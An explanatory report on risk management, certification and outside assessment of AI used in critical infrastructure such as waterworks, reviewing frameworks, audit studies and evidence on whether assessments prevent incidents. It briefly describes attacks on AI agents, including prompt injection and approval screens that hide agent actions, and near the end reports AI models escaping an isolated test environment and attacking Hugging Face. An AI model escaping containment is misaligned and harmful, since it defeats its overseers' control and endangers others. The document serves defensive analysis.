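If a supplier retrains a chlorine model every month, the model goes through 48 versions between two CER assessments four years apart. ISO/IEC 23894 calls dynamic risk management particularly important for AI because the systems, customers' expectations and the law keep changing. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires a continuous risk management process with regular reviews.

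A monthly risk workshop is unrealistic, so the utility can attach a few tests to each row of the risk register, such as checks of the dose for river water, a cold spell and a sensor that reads too high. The retraining software runs these tests on every new version. If the results stay within agreed bounds, the risk scores stand. If the dose for river water moves by more than, say, 5 per cent, the water quality manager must rescore the drift risk before the new version goes into service.

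The bounds should apply to the total change since the last full review as well as to each monthly step. If a model's dose fell by 1 per cent a month, the model would pass every monthly check, but the dose would be more than 11 per cent lower after a year.

### When the supplier holds the facts

Scoring the poisoning row properly requires information from both the utility and the supplier. The utility knows its sensors, water sources and technicians, while the supplier knows the training method, the test results, the design of the cloud service and the faults that other customers have reported. Article 9 entitles the deployer to certain information and, where appropriate, training, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to hand over its whole risk management file.

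The most useful part of that file is the list of remaining risks and the conditions under which the supplier accepted them. For example, a supplier may have accepted the risk of a low dose because it assumed that a trained technician checks each recommendation and the source water stays within a certain range. Both assumptions may fail at a works with one technician on the night shift and a new river intake, and the supplier's acceptance then gives the utility no assurance.

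A purchase contract can require this list, an update after each significant change, and notice of faults at other sites. If a supplier refuses to disclose a fact, the utility can enter the worst credible value in the register. A bid with several such entries will need more safeguards and may lose to a more open competitor. This works only if there is a competitor, and specialised plant software doesn't always have one.

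### Many utilities, one model

Each utility's risk register can look reasonable while the region as a whole is exposed. Suppose a chlorine model is unavailable on 1 per cent of days. If two neighbouring utilities have independent suppliers, both lose their model on the same day about once in 27 years (0.01 × 0.01 = 1 day in 10,000). If they share a supplier, both lose it on three or four days a year. Emergency plans often rely on a neighbour's spare water or staff, but the neighbour would have the same problem. A flaw in a shared model could also cause wrong doses in both cities at once, and comparing the two would reveal nothing unusual.

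The European Union requires member states to assess, at least every four years, how sectors depend on one another. A shared chlorine model fits badly into that analysis because it creates a dependence within one sector. The cloud provider counts as digital infrastructure, but the company that trains the model may belong to none of the listed sectors. Authorities could still find such shared dependences if operators recorded the model and its supplier uniformly in their registers. A utility can ask the supplier who else in the region uses the model, and make sure its own fallback doesn't rely on the same company.

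### From the plant to the board

A utility's board has to compare the risks of the chlorine model with those of floods, strikes and rising energy prices. NIST's draft SP 800-221r1, published on 22 October 2026, addresses this comparison. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), the registers for technology risks become input to an enterprise risk profile, which covers the whole organisation. The guidance is voluntary for a private utility, and comments are open until 7 December, according to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026).

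The draft covers cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, operational technology, connected devices and "super intelligence". NIST wants organisations to normalise risks from these areas (convert them to a common scale) and then aggregate them. The results should be in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against other risks.

Combining risk registers can reveal risks that are not visible in any single register. Suppose the utility's billing system and leak detector use the same cloud as the chlorine model. Three departments each record a cloud failure with a score of 4 for the organisation, and none of them considers it urgent. In the combined profile, the three entries become one event that stops billing, leak detection and dosing advice on the same day. The utility can recognise this only if each register names the cloud provider, because adding up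 the three scores would not show that the systems share one.

Normalisation also hides how large a single loss could be. Expressing the poisoning risk as €100,000 a year lets the board compare it with the expected cost of flooding, but the utility will pay nothing for decades and then perhaps €3 million at once. A utility with small reserves should therefore report the size of the single loss as well.

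Harm to people is harder to fit into the assessment. Illness that nobody traces to the waterworks costs the utility nothing and brings no bad press, and it counts as a mission failure only if the utility has defined its mission as supplying safe water. The revised draft recognises more than one way to quantify risk, so a utility that follows it doesn't have to express every risk in money. It can report the scores for harm to people to the board in a separate column, with a separate limit.

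## Is there evidence that these documents make AI systems more secure?

There is no direct evidence yet, because nobody appears to have compared security incidents in assessed and unassessed AI systems. Studies of the documents find gaps in them, especially for AI agents, and the few studies of how well assessors agree are small. Research on ordinary cybersecurity suggests that basic measures such as updates and two-factor authentication prevent incidents, but the evidence for certificates is mixed.

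Two auditors can use a catalogue that lists every known attack and still reach opposite verdicts on the same AI system. Even if they agree on every criterion, the criteria may do nothing to stop an attacker.

### Do the documents cover the known attacks?

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audited three documents line by line: NIST's AI RMF, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and a toolkit on AI and data protection from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Five researchers looked for "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They found 136, gave each a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, and recorded its cause, such as a vague term or missing instructions. Four industry experts then checked a selection that favoured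 the most serious concerns.

The best-known result is that the NIST framework leaves 69 per cent of the identified risks "unaddressed", compared with 75 per cent for ALTAI and 80 per cent for the ICO toolkit. The study counts a concern as unaddressed if the researchers rated it high or extremely high, so the percentages describe how serious the concerns are, not how many attacks a document ignores. The calculation also leaves out anything the document handles well.

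The percentages also don't match the counts that Madhavan and colleagues give in their chapters on each document:

| | NIST AI RMF | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns found | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| Rated high or extremely high | 49 | 17 | 19 |
| Share calculated from these counts | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Share reported as "unaddressed" | 69% | 75% | 80% |

On these counts, the three documents are almost equal, so the ranking no longer holds. Elsewhere in the paper, the NIST figure is 56 per cent. Madhavan and colleagues kept the original percentages in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

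ALTAI ranks last, with 0.51, on a second measure, the "attack vector potential index". The index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and adds up the products. The result is high when most concerns have the same cause, as 19 of ALTAI's 28 do. A document with a single trivial flaw would score 1, the worst possible value, so the index does not measure exposure to attack.

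The audit still supports the narrower conclusion that an operator can't use these documents as a security specification. The researchers agreed closely on which passages were problematic, with reliability values between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many of their examples are convincing. The NIST material refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and 32 of the 78 concerns they raised about it involve missing instructions. The documents were never meant to be a security specification, as Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge for ALTAI and the ICO toolkit.

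The audit ended in May 2024, two months before NIST published a companion profile for generative AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that the profile covers 12 risk areas and suggests more than 200 actions. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) compares several other documents and finds that the NIST framework provides a vocabulary for governance but deliberately prescribes little. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, has no assessment procedure. The list of LLM vulnerabilities from OWASP, a software security non-profit, has no method that covers the whole life of a system. Because these documents fill some of each other's gaps, an operator that combines them will have fewer gaps than an audit of any one would suggest.

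### Catalogues that predate AI agents

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act contain no references to agents or autonomous AI systems. This overstates the gap in the AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy". An agent that protects a water main can be classified as high-risk under the Act, like any other AI system.

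These texts lack practical detail, such as how to protect the memory an agent keeps between tasks, or who is responsible when one agent passes a task to another. Newer documents deal with agents directly. OWASP published a list of the top ten risks for agent applications in December 2025, and Singapore followed with a framework in January 2026. NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February.

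Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's guidance on agents scored highest, at 65.3 per cent. The framework from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, scored 50.8 per cent and the NIST AI RMF 48.7 per cent. One of the threats is an approval screen that reduces a chain of actions by several agents to a single harmless-looking button. At a waterworks, an employee might approve "update night schedule" without seeing that another agent will also change a pressure limit.

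These percentages probably overstate how well the frameworks cover threats. The study uses a three-point scale with an expected average of at least 2, which suggests that the scale runs from 1 to 3. If so, a framework that covered no threats would still score 33 per cent. If no coverage counted as zero, OWASP's score would be about 48 per cent and NIST's about 23 per cent. According to the abstract, no framework covers the majority of any category of threats. That is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 65.3 per cent, and a scale starting at 1 would help to explain the discrepancy.

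The choice of threats, however, puts NIST at a disadvantage because the list leaves out risks that its publications already cover. A generative AI model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats and was instructed to explain how each differed from risks already documented for single AI systems, including those in NIST's publications. One certified specialist did the first review. The study is better evidence that agents create new problems than of what share of those problems any framework covers.

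### Do the recommended defences work?

A document can name the right attack and still recommend a defence that fails. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a November review of 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, identified 660 pairs of an attack and a proposed safeguard. Only 278 had a direct assessment, and the safeguard provided strong coverage in 32, about 5 per cent of the 660. Significant gaps remain for attacks that take effect after a delay, depend on the meaning of a text, combine several steps, or continue after the attacker has broken in.

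These figures are for single safeguards. Operators usually combine several, which together may stop an attack that would get past any one of them. But a determined attacker can study a defence and adapt, so a test with a fixed set of attacks can make the defence look stronger than it is. A supplier may in good faith meet a criterion such as "protects against prompt injection" with a filter that stops only older attacks. If an agent can control a pump, the operator should rely more on the conventional limiter and trip than on these safeguards.

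### Do assessors reach the same verdict?

No published study appears to have given the same AI system to two independent teams and compared their verdicts under AIC4, the Fraunhofer catalogue or the draft European standard. The closest is a much smaller test in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), in which two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 cases, differed by one point in 11, and differed by more than one point in the remaining case.

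After correction for chance, agreement was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalises large differences (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). With only 30 cases, the true rate of exact agreement could be from about 42 to 75 per cent. The conditions also favoured agreement, because the assessors had a written scoring guide and fixed files to inspect. An auditor who chooses samples and interviews staff has more room for judgement. A difference of one level matters most when the pass mark lies between the two scores.

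Huang and colleagues propose reducing this variation by having software calculate the risk levels from the scores. They proved that the same scores always give the same result and that a stronger control never raises the calculated risk. People still have to assign the scores and decide which controls count against which attack. In one trial, they raised several scores for the open-source project KServe to the maximum, and its risk index fell from 198 to 184. The proof already guaranteed that the index would not rise, and nobody attacked the software to test whether it had become more secure.

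Assessors can also disagree because they test different things. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI system audits, found that some audits described as covering a whole system measure only the model. If one assessor tests only the pump model and another also tests the gateway that supplies its data, the first may pass the system and the second may fail it, even if each is right about the parts they tested.

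Results also depend on how a system is configured. In an experiment on AI for public services, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found that the same score threshold flagged between 0.9 and 41 per cent of outputs for human review, depending on the configuration. For 10,000 outputs, that is between 90 and 4,100 cases, and a team able to review 90 would be overwhelmed by 4,100. The British and EU rules that the study examined do not consistently require anyone to report such effects. An assessment report should therefore state the exact configuration, and the operator should check that its own matches.

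### Do assessed systems suffer fewer incidents?

No published study appears to answer this question for AI, and one is unlikely before the AI Act's high-risk rules for infrastructure take effect. Even then, a study would have to be very large if incidents are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of AI systems in plants have a security incident each year and an assessment halves that rate. Researchers would have to follow about 2,300 assessed and 2,300 unassessed systems for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

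The closest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where simple comparisons between companies are misleading. Companies often invest in security after an attack, and those that attract attackers have more reason to invest. The best-protected companies can therefore report the most incidents, even if their protection works.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found this pattern in an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021. To get around it, they compared firms that reported fully implementing a June 2017 government directive on cyber defence with firms that knew about the directive but had implemented it partly or not at all. Firms that followed the directive probably adopted their measures before the year for which they reported incidents, so attacks that year are less likely to have prompted those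 measures.

| | Full implementation | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of security measures, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Firms that had to handle an attack in the past 12 months | 42% | 49% |

The method adjusts for firm size, industry and other features that attract attackers, then attributes the difference in attacks to the difference in measures. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic measures reduced the estimated probability of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent. The six are strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

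This evidence is useful, but it depends on a strong assumption. The two groups differ by only about one measure on average, so the method attributes most of the gap in attacks to that measure. If firms that follow directives also have more attentive staff, part of the gap is due to the staff. Gandal and colleagues themselves interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance. "Handling an attack" also includes failed attempts, and the survey left out finance and health care.

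Two American hospital studies they cite show that the timing of security investment matters. In one, hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. The other separated earlier from later investment and found that hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have another.

The evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 certificates is weaker. *An Effect Analysis of ISO/IEC 27001 Certification on Technical Security of Norwegian Grid Operators* (2023), by Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, predicts better technical security for small operators with a certificate, is inconclusive for medium-sized ones, and indicates a negative effect for large ones. This may be because a small operator gains a lot from its first orderly security programme, while a large one already has a programme and spends the extra effort on paperwork. The study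 measured technical security, so it does not show whether certified operators had fewer incidents. Toftegaard's later doctoral thesis concludes that rules should combine management and technical requirements and take account of an operator's size.

Sellers of certification sometimes make much stronger claims. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* argues that companies should get certified because no certified company appears on a list of large breaches. But by its own figures, only about 24,000 companies had a certificate in 2014. If 1 per cent of the companies at risk of such breaches were certified, a list of 20 breaches would include no certified companies about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰), even if certification had no effect.

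For an operator, this evidence supports securing the servers and accounts around a model first. It doesn't show whether AI-specific measures, such as provenance records or adversarial tests, prevent incidents. The reasons for using those measures come from known attacks and engineering judgement.

### Who should do the assessing?

Most providers of high-risk AI for infrastructure will assess their own products. *Frontier-KI*, published in the German IT magazine manage it on 3 November 2026, reports that the TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab have called for independent testing of powerful AI. They propose evaluations during development, before release and in operation, covering the model's abilities, safeguards and real conditions of use. Testing organisations that know the sector would help to assess AI in industrial plants, transport and energy supply. This is a political demand, and there is no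 general legal duty to carry out such testing.

The main argument for outside testing is that suppliers have a conflict of interest, and the opacity of AI models adds to the concern. Aleksandra Sowa points out in *Trial, Error, Trust* (Das Informatik-Magazin, 2026) that companies have been able to sell models they can't explain, and that even leading scientists often don't understand how these models work. But opacity also makes outside testing harder, because outside testers usually know less about the training data than the developer does.

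The testing companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. In the German parliament's lobby register, TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) lists practical procedures for designating testing bodies and maintaining the level of protection among its aims. This interest is a good reason to ask for results, which the announcements of the TÜV pilots left out, though it doesn't make the companies' argument wrong.

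Cost is the most common objection, and it affects small suppliers most. Supporters can reply that one report serves many customers. That argument holds for a standard cloud service, but less well for a pump model that every waterworks retrains on its own data.

Assessors are scarce, and some of the evidence comes from the testers themselves. In an undated release, TÜV SÜD says the procedures for establishing and designating notified bodies under the AI Act are still under way. *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026), from the association TÜV-Verband, calls for accreditation, the formal check of a testing body's competence, to be ready when new rules need it. However, faster accreditation doesn't train people who understand machine learning, control systems and waterworks. If a country had 20 such assessors, and each assessment took 30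 of one assessor's 200 working days, they could complete about 133 a year. Assessing every version of a single model retrained monthly would take up 12 of these. Outside assessors could realistically check only the retraining procedure and its automatic tests, plus an occasional individual version.

**Duplicated audits** waste some of this scarce time. A supplier may have to show the same access controls to auditors for C5, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* combines ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act in one taxonomy, which can help a supplier organise its evidence, but an auditor who has to sign an opinion may still want to repeat the checks. Separate tests of the model are justified because the documents cover different objects. There is less reason to check access records separately, since several auditors could share them.

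Outside testing is most justified when a failure could injure people and the supplier has set its own pass mark. For a model that only schedules maintenance, the operator's own test on held-back data may be enough. The Norwegian results are also a reason not to pay an outside assessor who examines only the management system.

**Checklists become outdated**, whoever applies them. Sowa describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models being tested used unknown flaws to escape an isolated environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, the British government recommended measures including Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic security. Sowa considers that advice right but no longer sufficient, because decades of careless software development have left countless flaws for AI to find. A checklist can help establish whether an operator has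 fixed known flaws, but it can't list unknown ones. The Israeli survey suggests that basic measures are still worth having, although its data date from before AI could find flaws on this scale.

An assessment can at least state the conditions under which it expires. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that auditors state which changes to the system, its use or current knowledge would make their result obsolete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "live certification", in which a certificate is downgraded or goes back for review when its assumptions no longer hold. For the pump model, the conditions could include new sensors, a different base model or a newly published attack.
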